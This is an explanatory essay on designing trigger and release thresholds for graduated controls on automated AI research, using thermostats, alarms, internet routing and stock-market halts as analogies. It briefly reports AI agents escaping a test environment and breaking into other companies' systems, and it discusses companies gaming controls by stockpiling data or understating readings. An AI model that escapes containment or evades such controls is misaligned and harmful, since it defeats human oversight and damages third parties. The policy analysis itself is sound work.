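# Hysteresis between trigger and release thresholds in graduated AI controls

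## What graduated controls on automated AI research are, and why lifting them needs its own rule

A graduated control on automated AI research is a restriction with several levels of strictness, each of which takes effect under its own stated condition. Automated AI research means AI systems building and improving AI systems with little or no human labour. During 2026, companies, researchers and legislators in the United States proposed restrictions that could serve as levels of such a control. They focused mostly on how much measured danger should trigger a restriction.

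A restriction also has to end at some point, or give way to a milder one. Lifting it as soon as the measurement drops back below the value that triggered it works badly when the measurement is noisy. Engineers who design thermostats and similar switches therefore use different values for switching on and switching off, and call the resulting behaviour hysteresis.

### Why some people want to be able to slow AI research

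In August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of research and development work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, with only high-level human supervision. The figure was 1% in March. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* and describe a worrying feedback loop in which better AI systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which builds still better systems.

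Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research effort, written r. If r is below 1, good ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at the same pace, and if r is above 1, it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation, and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

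Several things could slow automated AI research: experiments need computing power, training runs can last three months or more, and some research tasks may be hard to automate. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, noted in August 2026 that independent benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up in AI capabilities.

One reason to be able to slow the loop is that some defences take physical time to put in place. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, as Chan and colleagues point out, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer a vaccine. Another reason is that developers may need time to keep AI systems under control. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging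 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers spent the time on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He added that by pacing he did not mean halting training.

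An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" had already raised the matter with the US government. It appeared on July 28, 2026, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded 1,324 signatures from employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories wrote that the world lacks the tools to pace progress across the whole frontier, and they asked the government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, or specify what the tools should be or what should trigger their use.

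IFP tried to fill that in. It broke the letter into three claims: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. IFP found empirical support for rapid progress towards automation, but judged that the claims about risk and pacing rest more on qualitative argument. It therefore proposed making pacing conditional. Government and industry would specify in advance which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move computing power and staff from those activities into spreading existing AI more widely, or into research on safer models and on society's ability to withstand AI-driven disruption.

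IFP does not argue that automation today justifies such a step. An "if-then" scheme is attractive because people with very different forecasts can accept it, since those who expect the threshold will not be reached give up little. They still have to agree on what the threshold measures, which is harder than it looks. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count as self-improvement, and whether it would count if the agent also ran the experiments and picked the best results.

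### An illustrative ladder

The ladder below and its percentages are hypothetical, and no government or company has adopted it. The percentages refer to the share of a company's AI research work that AI systems complete with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic reported 26% on this measure.

| Level | What the company must do | Hypothetical trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Report how far AI has automated its research, and any incidents | 10% |
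| Outside testing | Let independent evaluators test a new model before internal use | 25% |
| Limits on research use | Keep its newest models out of AI research | 50% |
| Halt | Stop developing more capable models | 80% |

The levels are cumulative, so a company subject to the limits on research use would still have to report and undergo tests. On these made-up figures, Anthropic would be at the outside testing level.

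Proposals exist for every level, although their sponsors did not design them as steps of one ladder. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider standardised reporting of indicators such as the fraction of research contributions that come from AI systems. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, sets out five principles for legislation, which include testing, auditing and evaluators embedded inside the companies. For limits on research use, the best guess of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), is a rule that companies may use for AI research only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The closest proposal to the halt is the AI Kill Switch Act, which, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to take emergency action against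 AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm.

### One threshold and a noisy signal

The signal is the measurement or assessment that an authority uses to decide whether to impose or lift a control. The trigger threshold is the value of the signal at which a restriction comes into force, and the release threshold is the value at which it ends. The gap is the distance between the two thresholds. If a rule uses the same value for both, the gap is zero.

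Suppose a regulator reads the signal once a week and applies the simplest rule to the limits on research use, turning them on at the 50% trigger or above and off below it. Even if little is changing at the company, the readings will move slightly. The AI share dips in a week when staff have to debug a failing training run by hand, and rises in a week of routine experiments.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
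|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 48% | 51% | 49% | 52% | 49% | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Restriction | off | on | off | on | off | off | on | off |

The signal stays within two and a half points of its average, which is just under 50%, yet the restriction changes state six times in eight weeks. Flapping is this repeated switching on and off while the underlying danger barely changes. A higher single threshold would not prevent it. At 53%, the restriction would stay off throughout these eight weeks, but flapping would begin when the signal drifted up to 53%.

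If the restriction has a separate release threshold of 45%, five points below the trigger, it comes on in week 2 and stays on through week 8. The signal is 48% in both week 1 and week 6, but the restriction is off in week 1 and on in week 6 because the signal crossed the trigger in between and had not since fallen to the release threshold. The control's present state therefore depends on its past as well as on the current reading, which is called hysteresis.

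Each switch in the table makes work for the laboratory. When the restriction comes on, staff must take the newest model out of their research, hand its tasks to an older model or to people, and show an auditor that they have done so. When the restriction lifts a week later, they undo it all. A three-month training run cannot follow a rule that reverses every seven days. Events in 2026 roughly show the scale of a single switch, although they concerned access to models more than research. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were out of service for several weeks under export controls, Fortune reported, and OpenAI had to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in tiers with limited access.

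A control that repeatedly switches on and off may also add little safety. AI Futures Project warns that under a full pause, companies might generate data in advance and save it for later. If the restriction lifted every other week, a company could prepare during the restricted weeks and catch up in the unrestricted ones.

Repeatedly imposing and lifting restrictions also burdens the regulator. To enforce limits on research use, auditors would have to examine what a model is doing and judge whether it counts as AI research, starting again each time the restriction came on. Each order also needs a justification that can withstand a challenge. Amodei, quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), asks for a well-defined administrative process behind any decision to block a model, and such a process seems unlikely to complete six decisions in eight weeks.

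People may also stop taking the control seriously if it triggers too often. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found a related weakness in rules for escalating AI incidents. When a harm is continuous and worldwide, some of the conditions for escalation are always met, so meeting them conveys no information. A control that triggers every other week is probably not much more informative.

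### Detailed triggers, vague exits

A rule can't have a gap between its trigger and release thresholds unless it specifies a release threshold, and the proposals of 2026 give much less detail on release than on triggers. IFP's paper is a fair test of this because it is among the more careful ones. Its sample triggers include a rate of capability improvement above some limit, and an AI system devising an efficient attack on a widely used encryption standard such as RSA or AES. For biology, the trigger could be someone using an AI system to design and make an effective weapon with less than a set sum invested in commercially available equipment. For misalignment, it could be one or more incidents that cause a set amount of harm over a period. IFP offers these as examples and not proposals, and crossing one would only lead to considering a response, but they do show what sort of event would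 count.

IFP gives no comparable list of conditions for ending a reallocation of resources. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's hub for evaluating AI, to write guidelines for rapid capability growth, and names seven things they should cover at a minimum. These include risk thresholds, if-then commitments and levels of human oversight, but not the conditions for ending a reallocation. IFP does hint at such conditions when it says that safety research could produce solutions that allow automated research to continue, and that greater resilience could raise the threshold at which pacing becomes necessary.

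If greater resilience from better defences justifies a higher threshold, a restriction can end without the signal falling. This may be the more realistic route for AI. The automated share of research may dip from week to week, but at Anthropic it rose steeply over five months, and a restriction that stays in place until it falls back could last indefinitely. IFP does not say how much resilience would justify a given rise in the threshold, or who would certify that resilience.

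Other proposals have looser exit conditions. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the laboratories to work together until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of their race. This exit condition includes no measure of either safety progress or the pace of the race. AI Futures Project describes its full pause as a stopgap until measures that allow training to resume are in place, so the exit depends on lawmakers finishing the next rule.

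The group's preferred long-run scheme is more exact. It would cap the existential risk that a company may incur at, for example, 1% per month, based on a weighted average of several outside assessors' estimates. A company that gets back under the cap complies again, so the scheme does imply a release. But the same figure serves as both trigger and release, so if the average of these expert guesses moved back and forth between 0.9% and 1.1%, the controls would switch on and off repeatedly, as in the table.

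The imbalance is understandable, because people who fear that governments will lack the means to restrain AI naturally work on those means first. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper about that fear, defines the option to restrain AI development as a capacity to impose restrictions. Leaving the release rule for later is also risky, though. Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare their measures in advance. The same reasoning applies to the end of a restriction, when the companies under it will be pressing for relief. In September 2026, Connor Martin observed in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Officials can resist such pressure more easily if the release rule was set before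 it began.

Such a rule can base the release on a fixed time limit, sustained evidence or official judgement. Amodei's proposed waiting period, an example of a time limit, would bar companies for 60 to 90 days from using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Under a rule of sustained evidence, the signal must stay below the release threshold for a set time before the restriction loosens. Official judgement leaves the decision to a named person or agency. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders. Whoever can order a halt must at some point decide whether to end it. Lorica's question about who decides that a model is safe enough applies most directly to this kind of release. A rule can also combine these methods. Amodei's waiting period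 has a fixed length by default, but a qualified agency could extend it substantially.

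## How a gap between two thresholds stops a control from flapping

A thermostat that keeps a room near 20 degrees might turn the heating on when the temperature falls to 19 and off when it reaches 21. Between those temperatures, it leaves the heating as it is. With a single switching temperature, every draught from an open door would restart the boiler. A control on AI research comes on when the reading is high rather than low, but a gap between its trigger and release thresholds prevents repeated switching in the same way.

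Electronic engineers get this behaviour from the Schmitt trigger, a circuit that turns a noisy voltage into a clean signal with only two levels. The circuit feeds part of its output back to its input. While the output is high, this feedback adds to the input, so the incoming voltage has to drop well below the level that switched the output on before the output switches off. The circuit doesn't store past voltages because its present output is enough to determine which threshold applies.

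### The switching rule

Let x be this week's reading of the signal, T the trigger threshold and R the release threshold, with R below T. The rule is then:

- if x ≥ T, the restriction is on;
- if x ≤ R, the restriction is off;
- if x lies between R and T, the restriction stays as it was last week.

On a graph with the signal along the bottom and the state of the restriction up the side, the rule traces a rectangle. As the signal rises from a low value, the plotted point moves right along the bottom edge, past R, with the restriction off. At T it jumps to the top edge, where the restriction is on. When the signal falls again, the point moves left along the top edge, back past T, and drops to the bottom only at R.

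The gap delays lifting the restriction but not imposing it, because the whole gap lies below the trigger, T. A single reading at T still turns the restriction on that week.

### A worked example with weekly noise

Suppose the true danger stays exactly at the trigger, T, and each weekly reading is T plus normally distributed noise that is independent from week to week. The standard deviation was about 1.5 percentage points in the previous section's eight weeks of readings. With a trigger at 50%, a gap of two standard deviations would put the release threshold at 47%.

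With a single threshold T, each reading is equally likely to land above or below it. The restriction switches whenever a reading lands on the opposite side from the previous one, which happens half the time, or about 26 times over 52 weeks.

In the next case, R is two standard deviations below T. The restriction comes on at the first reading above T, after two weeks on average. It ends only at a reading of R or lower. About 2.3% of readings in a normal distribution are that low, so the average wait is 1/0.02275, or 44 weeks. Switching on and then off takes 46 weeks on average, so a year contains 2 × 52/46, or about 2.3 switches.

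A persistence rule gets a similar result without a second threshold. It requires the signal to stay past a threshold for a set time before the control changes. Suppose the restriction ends only after four consecutive weeks below T, and let W(n) be the average wait for n such weeks in a row. A run of n weeks needs a run of n − 1 weeks and then one more week below T. Half the time, that last reading is above T and the count restarts from zero. So W(n) = W(n − 1) + 1 + ½W(n), which simplifies to W(n) = 2 × (W(n − 1) + 1). A single week below T takes 2 weeks on average, two in a row take 6, three take 14 and four take 30. Adding the two weeks when the restriction is off makes the cycle 32 weeks long, which gives 2 × 52/32, or about 3.3 switches a year.

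A third device is the minimum hold, a period during which the restriction stays on whatever the signal does. If the hold is 12 weeks and the first reading below T after that ends the restriction, the restriction lasts 13 weeks on average and switches on or off about 6.9 times a year. That is more often than under the other two devices, but a minimum hold sets a firm upper limit, which here is eight switches a year however wildly the readings vary.

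| Rule | Average weeks on | Average weeks off | Switches a year | Share of time on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 2 | 2 | 26 | 50% |
| Gap of 1 standard deviation | 6.3 | 2 | 12.5 | 76% |
| Gap of 2 standard deviations | 44 | 2 | 2.3 | 96% |
| Gap of 3 standard deviations | 741 | 2 | 0.14 | 99.7% |
| One threshold, four weeks below it | 30 | 2 | 3.3 | 94% |
| One threshold, 12-week minimum hold | 13 | 2 | 6.9 | 87% |

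The last column shows that when the danger is right at the trigger threshold, every rule that switches less also keeps the restriction on for more of the time. A gap of three standard deviations keeps it on almost permanently. How much extra restriction is worth accepting depends on the harm from releasing too late and from releasing too early.

The example overstates the benefit of the persistence rule, because real readings are seldom independent. A difficult training run may occupy a laboratory's staff for a month and lower the AI share every week. Suppose each reading has an 80% chance of landing on the same side of T as the one before. A single threshold then produces 0.2 × 52, or 10.4, switches a year. Under the persistence rule, the same reasoning as before gives an average wait of 14.5 weeks for four readings in a row below T, then an average of five weeks with the control off, which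 makes 5.3 switches a year. The rule cut the number of switches to an eighth when the noise was independent, but only halves it here. Once one reading is low, the next three often are too, so they add little information.

The gap limits switching more reliably because its limit doesn't depend on how the weeks are related. Only 2.3% of readings, or 1.2 weeks a year, fall more than two standard deviations below the mean. Each release needs at least one such week, so there can be at most 1.2 releases, or 2.4 switches, a year on average. This limit holds only if the standard deviation includes the slow swings. An analyst who estimated it from a few neighbouring weeks would get too small a figure and set the gap too narrow.

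### Deadbands and delay timers in industrial alarms

Refineries and power stations have long had to deal with flapping, because a control room may receive readings from thousands of sensors, each with its own alarm. Engineers call an alarm that repeatedly goes on and off a chattering alarm, and they call the gap between the trigger and release thresholds a deadband. They also use two timers: an on-delay, which triggers the alarm only after the reading has stayed past the limit for a set time, and an off-delay, which delays clearing the alarm and is therefore a persistence rule for release.

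According to ISA Interchange, the blog of the International Society of Automation, a deadband of just 1% or an off-delay of just five seconds greatly reduces chattering, and an off-delay of 60 seconds turns a cluster of alarms into one. exida, a safety consultancy, lists starting values from an industry guide, EEMUA 191: 5% for flow, 2% for level and pressure, and 1% for temperature and composition. The software company Hexagon gives 5% for level. The difference matters little because both companies tell engineers to adjust the value to the signal.

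A quiz question on ISA Interchange shows how an engineer chooses the gap, or deadband. A pressure reading carries noise of just under 2%, and its normal value lies 10% below the alarm limit. A deadband of 1% is smaller than the noise, so the alarm will probably chatter. With a deadband of 10%, the alarm stays on until the pressure has fallen below its normal operating value. The answer is 2%, just wider than the noise. A 5% deadband would also stop the chatter, but it would use up a good part of the distance between normal operation and the alarm. A release threshold for AI research faces the same two limits, but nobody knows the "normal" value of the AI share.

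Deadbands work only for readings that vary by degree. Octave's *Taming the wild alarm system* points out that they do nothing for a switch that is simply on or off, whereas timers work for both kinds of signal. Some of the triggers that IFP suggested are on-off, such as whether an AI system has devised an efficient attack on a widely used encryption standard. The release rule for a trigger like that has to be based on time or judgement.

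An on-delay needs more caution than an off-delay, which keeps the restriction in force while the timer runs. OPC Foundation's *B.1.5 Example for On-Delay, Off Delay and ReAlarmTime* gives the example of an electric motor, which draws a large current for a moment when it starts. An on-delay ignores that spike and still catches a current that stays high. Engineers can safely wait because they know what a starting motor looks like and that it does no harm. A regulator who waited several weeks to confirm a jump in automated research would give up protection during the weeks when progress might be fastest.

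The main American alarm standard, ISA-18.2, requires control systems to offer a deadband, and a technical report from ISA (2024) treats the choice of deadbands and delay times as part of basic alarm design. Plants still neglect these settings, and Hexagon reports that almost every system it examines has hundreds of sensors with the deadband at zero. The opposite fault, a "stale" alarm that has stayed on for more than 24 hours, is also common enough for the industry to count. Operators learn to ignore both chattering and stale alarms. The performance targets that Emerson, a supplier of control systems, reproduces allow no chattering alarms and fewer than five stale ones.

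### Switching between controllers, and what the theory guarantees

Rules of thumb are enough for a pressure alarm, but control theorists wanted proofs because they were working on machines where too much switching can do damage by itself. When engineers cannot predict exactly how an aircraft or a chemical plant will behave, they can prepare several controllers, each suited to a different guess about the system, and add a supervisor program. The supervisor keeps a running total of each guess's recent prediction errors and switches to the controller for the guess with the smallest total. When two guesses do about equally well, noise alone can make the supervisor switch back and forth between their controllers. Rapid switching can make the system unstable even if each controller would keep it steady on its own.

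One remedy is hysteresis. In its simplest form, the supervisor switches controllers only when another guess outperforms the current one by a fixed proportion, such as 10%. Another remedy is a dwell time, the theorists' version of the minimum hold, which keeps each controller active for at least a set period. A looser condition, the average dwell time, allows occasional bursts of quick switches but limits the number of switches in any interval to a constant plus the interval's length divided by the average dwell time.

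Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse (2003), in *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems*, designed a hysteresis rule for systems whose unknown parameters can take any value in a continuous range. They derived a limit on how many times the rule can switch in any interval, and proved that the controlled system remains stable under any bounded noise and disturbances. The result still holds if the engineers' model of the system has small enough errors. It requires only that switching be slow enough on average, not that it ever stop.

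This guarantee is stronger than the weekly example's, where 2.3 switches a year is only an average and an unlucky year could bring six. But it assumes that the noise is bounded and that the system is linear, which roughly means that its response is proportional to its input. It also assumes that at least one of the prepared controllers suits the system, whatever its parameters turn out to be. An AI laboratory whose output speeds up its own research is not a linear system, and no government can be sure that any of its graduated restrictions would be adequate. The number of switches still matters for AI controls, because a company that saves up data during a restriction can exploit each switch.

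### Route flap damping on the internet

The internet has run a control with separate trigger and release thresholds since the 1990s, and its operators have measured what went wrong. The internet consists of more than 70,000 separately managed networks, whose routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can reach and by what path. When a link fails, the router at its end withdraws the route, then announces it again when the link recovers. A faulty link can cause this repeatedly, which engineers call route flapping. In the early 1990s, every flap sent messages to every router in the core of the internet, sometimes so many that routers crashed.

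Engineers responded in 1993 with route flap damping. Villamizar, Chandra and Govindan (1998) described it in *BGP Route Flap Damping*, a proposed internet standard. They rejected the simplest remedy, a fixed timer on every change, because it would have to run for tens of minutes or even hours to stop flapping, and it would delay news about reliable routes as much as news about faulty ones. They wanted a control that treated routes more strictly if they had been unstable.

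Each router therefore keeps a penalty score for each route it learns from each neighbour. In the default settings on Cisco routers, a withdrawal adds 1,000 points and a change in the route's details adds 500. Between events, the penalty halves every 15 minutes. The router stops using the route when the penalty passes 2,000 (the suppress threshold) and starts using it again when the penalty falls below 750 (the reuse threshold). No route stays suppressed for more than an hour after it has become stable.

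Suppose a route fails three times at two-minute intervals. By the third failure, the first 1,000 points have decayed to 831 and the second to 912, so the penalty is 2,743 and the router suppresses the route. If the route then stays quiet, the penalty takes 1.87 half-lives, or 28 minutes, to fall to the release threshold of 750. Each further failure would add points and postpone the release. The penalty thus combines a gap between thresholds with a persistence rule that requires routes with worse records to stay stable for longer.

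The control's memory has to be long enough for the disturbance. Villamizar and colleagues describe a route that fails exactly every ten minutes, under a penalty that also halves every ten minutes. If each failure adds 1, the penalty climbs towards 2 (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on) but never reaches it, so with a suppress threshold of 2 the route would flap forever without triggering the control. A persistence rule can fail in a similar way when noise is correlated and the required run of good weeks is shorter than the swings in the signal.

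For several years operators regarded damping as part of what kept the internet stable. Then *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) showed that it could shut out sound routes because of how routers react to a withdrawal. A router that loses its best path switches to the next best one it knows of and announces that to its neighbours. The alternative often depends on the same dead link, but the router learns this only when further messages arrive, so it tries one path after another. A router further away receives all these announcements and adds penalty points for each.

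In the smallest standard example from Mao and colleagues, five networks are all linked to one another, and one of them withdraws a route once. A router attached to the group receives three path changes and then a withdrawal, which add up to 3 × 500 + 1,000 points, or slightly under 2,500 after decay. That is above the trigger threshold of 2,000, so when the route comes back a few minutes later, the router does not use it for at least 15 minutes. In simulations of larger groups, the delay rose to an hour. With damping switched off, the same routes were back in under 30 seconds. Mao and colleagues also simulated a fragment of the real internet, where a single withdrawal caused wrongful suppression in 11 of 50 runs. In one day of recorded traffic, they counted 8,533 message sequences that could have caused such suppression.

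They proposed fixing the measurement. After a withdrawal, routers work through alternatives, and each path they announce is less preferred than the last, whereas a truly flapping route alternates between better and worse. A router could tell the two apart by adding points only when the direction changed. In simulations, this removed the wrongful suppressions and let through at most eight extra messages before stopping a route that really was flapping.

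Neither the operators nor the manufacturers adopted the idea. Smith and Panigl (2006), in *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping*, advised networks to stop using damping altogether because they judged that it had become worse than the flapping it was meant to control. RIPE, the forum for European network operators, had recommended settings for damping five years earlier. By 2006, one measurement had found that a single withdrawal turned into 41 events a few networks away. Routers had also become powerful enough to cope with flapping, so the original danger had shrunk while damping's side effects remained.

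Route flap damping returned after researchers measured which address blocks caused the traffic. *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations on Route Flap Damping* (Bush, Pelsser and colleagues, 2013) reported that 3% of address blocks produced 36% of all update messages, and that 0.01% produced a tenth. A control aimed at those few blocks could leave the rest alone. The paper recommended raising the suppress threshold from 2,000 to at least 6,000. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014), published by the internet's standards body, advised cautious operators to raise it to 12,000. Slides from a 2002 RIPE meeting had already listed a higher threshold as a possible remedy, eleven years before it became official advice.

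The table shows Pelsser and colleagues' results for one week in 2010 and the shortest time a route would stay suppressed at each threshold. That time follows from the 15-minute half-life and the reuse threshold of 750.

| Suppress threshold | Address blocks damped | Cut in update messages | Shortest suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 13.16% | 47% | 21 minutes |
| 6,000 | 1.32% | 19% | 45 minutes |
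| 12,000 | 0.22% | 11% | 60 minutes |

At 6,000, the control loses more than half of its effect on traffic but no longer damps nine out of ten of the address blocks it used to. The reuse threshold did not change, so the change to 6,000 also widened the gap from 1,250 points to 5,250. The few routes that cross the higher threshold stay suppressed for longer. That is sensible if the routes above 6,000 are the unstable ones, and later evidence suggests that they mostly are. In *Revisiting Recommended BGP Route Flap Damping Configurations*, Mosig, Bush and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with newer data, after update traffic had grown tenfold, and found that the recommended settings still worked. In an article on the same work, *Should You Update Your Route Flap Damping Parameters?*, Mosig added that the old default of 2,000 would have made 29% of IPv4 address blocks unreachable from at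 least one of the networks in the sample during a single week.

The old default has nevertheless survived. Pelsser and colleagues asked manufacturers not to change it, for fear of disrupting networks that relied on it, and left operators to choose the better value themselves. Gray, Mosig and colleagues (2020), in *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping*, sent out test routes that flapped on purpose and tracked where they disappeared. At least 9% of the networks they measured still used damping, most of them with the outdated defaults. The first numbers written into a control can stay in use for many years after there is evidence against them, which is a reason to test them before the control takes effect. Pelsser and colleagues suggest a test mode in which the router calculates the penalties and shows what it would have suppressed, but suppresses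 nothing. A regulator could run a control on AI research in the same way for some months and count how often it would have switched.

### What a gap cannot cure

Route flap damping had a wide gap between its thresholds from the beginning and still worked badly. Separate thresholds stop a control from reacting to readings that scatter around the true value. They don't help when the readings are consistently wrong in one direction, as they were when one withdrawal counted as four events. A constant error shifts both thresholds by the same amount, so the gap between them doesn't change. If a restriction starts at 50% and ends at 45%, and a company's reports understate the AI share by six points, the restriction ends when the true share is 51%, which is above the level meant to trigger it. Averaging over more weeks does not help, because every week has the same error. People can also produce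 such errors deliberately. Pelsser and colleagues note that an attacker can fake flapping to have a victim's routes suppressed. A company under a restriction has the opposite motive, to make its own readings look calm.

A different problem arises when the control itself changes the signal. The thermostat's heating warms the room to 21 degrees, switches off, and comes on again when the room has cooled, so the two thresholds slow the cycle without ending it. That is the intended result in a house, but a rule that takes the newest models out of AI research will lower the share of research that AI completes, perhaps by enough to reach the release threshold within weeks. The fall would show that the company had complied, but it would give little evidence of what would happen once the models came back. A wider gap or a longer persistence rule would only lengthen the cycle.

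A gap also makes little difference when readings rise steadily, as Anthropic's AI share did, by an average of a little over one point a week. If readings varied around that trend with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the trend would take about five weeks to climb from two standard deviations below the trigger to two above it, so even a control with a single threshold would flap for little more than a month. After that, the restriction would stay in force under every rule in the first table, unless it pushed the share down itself, because the readings would no longer come near either threshold.

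## Release after a fixed time: trading halts and waiting periods for new AI models

A time limit will end a restriction even if the signal only rises and so never falls to a release threshold below the trigger. Since 1988, US stock exchanges have ended trading halts after a fixed time, and in November 2026 Anthropic adopted a time limit for restrictions on its own new models. Both are minimum holds with no other condition for release, so the restriction ends on schedule even if the danger has not fallen.

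### How the American circuit breaker works

The market-wide circuit breaker stops trading in all American shares and share options when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls far enough below its previous day's close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes three levels. A fall of 7% or 13% halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day. The first two levels apply only before 3:25 p.m., and each can halt trading only once a day.

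The index does not have to recover before trading resumes. A rule that reopened trading only once the index was back within 5% of the previous close would keep the market shut, because the index depends on prices set by trading and cannot climb during a halt. Since October 2020, index futures, which are contracts on the future value of the index, have resumed trading ten minutes into the halt, five minutes before shares, giving traders one clue about the index's value.

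Trading then restarts through a reopening auction. During the halt, investors can enter and cancel orders, but nothing trades. After the 15 minutes, the exchange that lists a share matches the accumulated orders at a single price, and other exchanges wait for this before trading the share. Some exchanges also set a collar, a range within which the auction price must fall. If the orders would match only at a price outside it, the exchange extends the auction to attract more orders. The fixed time therefore determines the earliest that trading can resume, and the auction adds the modest condition that buyers and sellers can agree on a plausible price.

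The once-a-day limit prevents flapping by switching off the trigger, whereas the gap and the persistence rule keep a restriction on for longer. After the first halt, the index can cross the 7% line repeatedly without stopping trading. Trading halts again only if the decline reaches 13%, so the market has fewer interruptions but also less protection.

The length of the halt depends more on how long it takes to process orders than on how long a panic lasts. The first circuit breaker came after the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 22.6% on October 19, 1987. It stopped trading for one or two hours, depending on the size of the fall. In 1996 the exchanges cut those times to 30 and 60 minutes, arguing that technology had made it faster to handle a large surplus of sell orders. The current 15-minute halt dates from 2012.

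### The four halts of March 2020

The current rules first stopped the market during the Covid-19 crash, when the index fell 7% on four days within a fortnight.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

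The mechanism worked. Exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every share in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But the index fell to a new low after all four halts, and on three of the four days it closed below the level that had triggered the halt. Fifteen minutes was too short each time if the purpose was to keep the market shut until the fall was over.

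The halts had a more limited purpose, and the evidence on whether they achieved it is mixed. The MWCB Working Group found that second-to-second movements in quoted prices were unusually large on the mornings of the halts and, after the reopening auctions, fell to about the level of other days that spring. The group concluded that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. That reading is generous, because trading is often most volatile just after the opening and might have settled anyway. The group also included the exchanges that run the mechanism.

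*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which compares changes in an affected group with changes in an unaffected one. It found that the halts made prices more volatile immediately after reopening and widened the spread between the prices at which investors could buy and sell. They also increased trading, particularly purchases of the shares that had fallen most. Investment Executive reports that the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, similarly found that selling pressure eased after the halts but spreads widened.

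Those minutes suggest that some prices had not settled when the halts ended. Individual shares have their own circuit breaker, which pauses trading if the price moves too fast in either direction. After the reopenings, it mostly stopped shares that were rising too fast, which means many had restarted too low. It was triggered most often on March 16, when the market-wide halt came one second after the opening and most shares had not yet traded.

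The working group recommended keeping the trigger levels and the 15-minute halt. The 2012 rules were still formally a pilot, which the exchanges had extended a year at a time, according to a 2021 filing with the SEC, the US markets regulator. The SEC made the rules permanent in March 2022.

### Halts that came back

The circuit breaker for individual shares also releases after a fixed time, but it can trigger any number of times a day. A share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The band then forms again around the new price and can trigger another pause.

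On August 24, 2015, as American shares fell steeply at the opening, this mechanism paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, an average of 2.7 times each. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the pauses were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose own shares trade on an exchange. These pauses occurred in 327 products, an average of 3.2 each, while 80% of such products had none. As with flapping routes on the internet, a minority of securities accounted for most of the switching.

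A fund's fair price depends on the prices of its holdings, and nearly half of the shares the funds held had not started trading on the New York Stock Exchange at the opening. Traders could not tell what the funds were worth, and a five-minute halt often ended before they had the information they needed. Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage Convergex, told an SEC committee that market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, often stayed out of the reopening auctions. This kept the cycle of halts going, according to SIFMA's summary, *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*.

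Auction collars that can extend a trading halt appear to reduce repeat pauses. In March 2020, two of the main listing exchanges for funds had them and Nasdaq did not. The MWCB Working Group found that funds with an extendable auction were less likely to pause again within five or 30 minutes of reopening. The exchanges list different funds, which could also explain the result. Nasdaq has since adopted the same feature.

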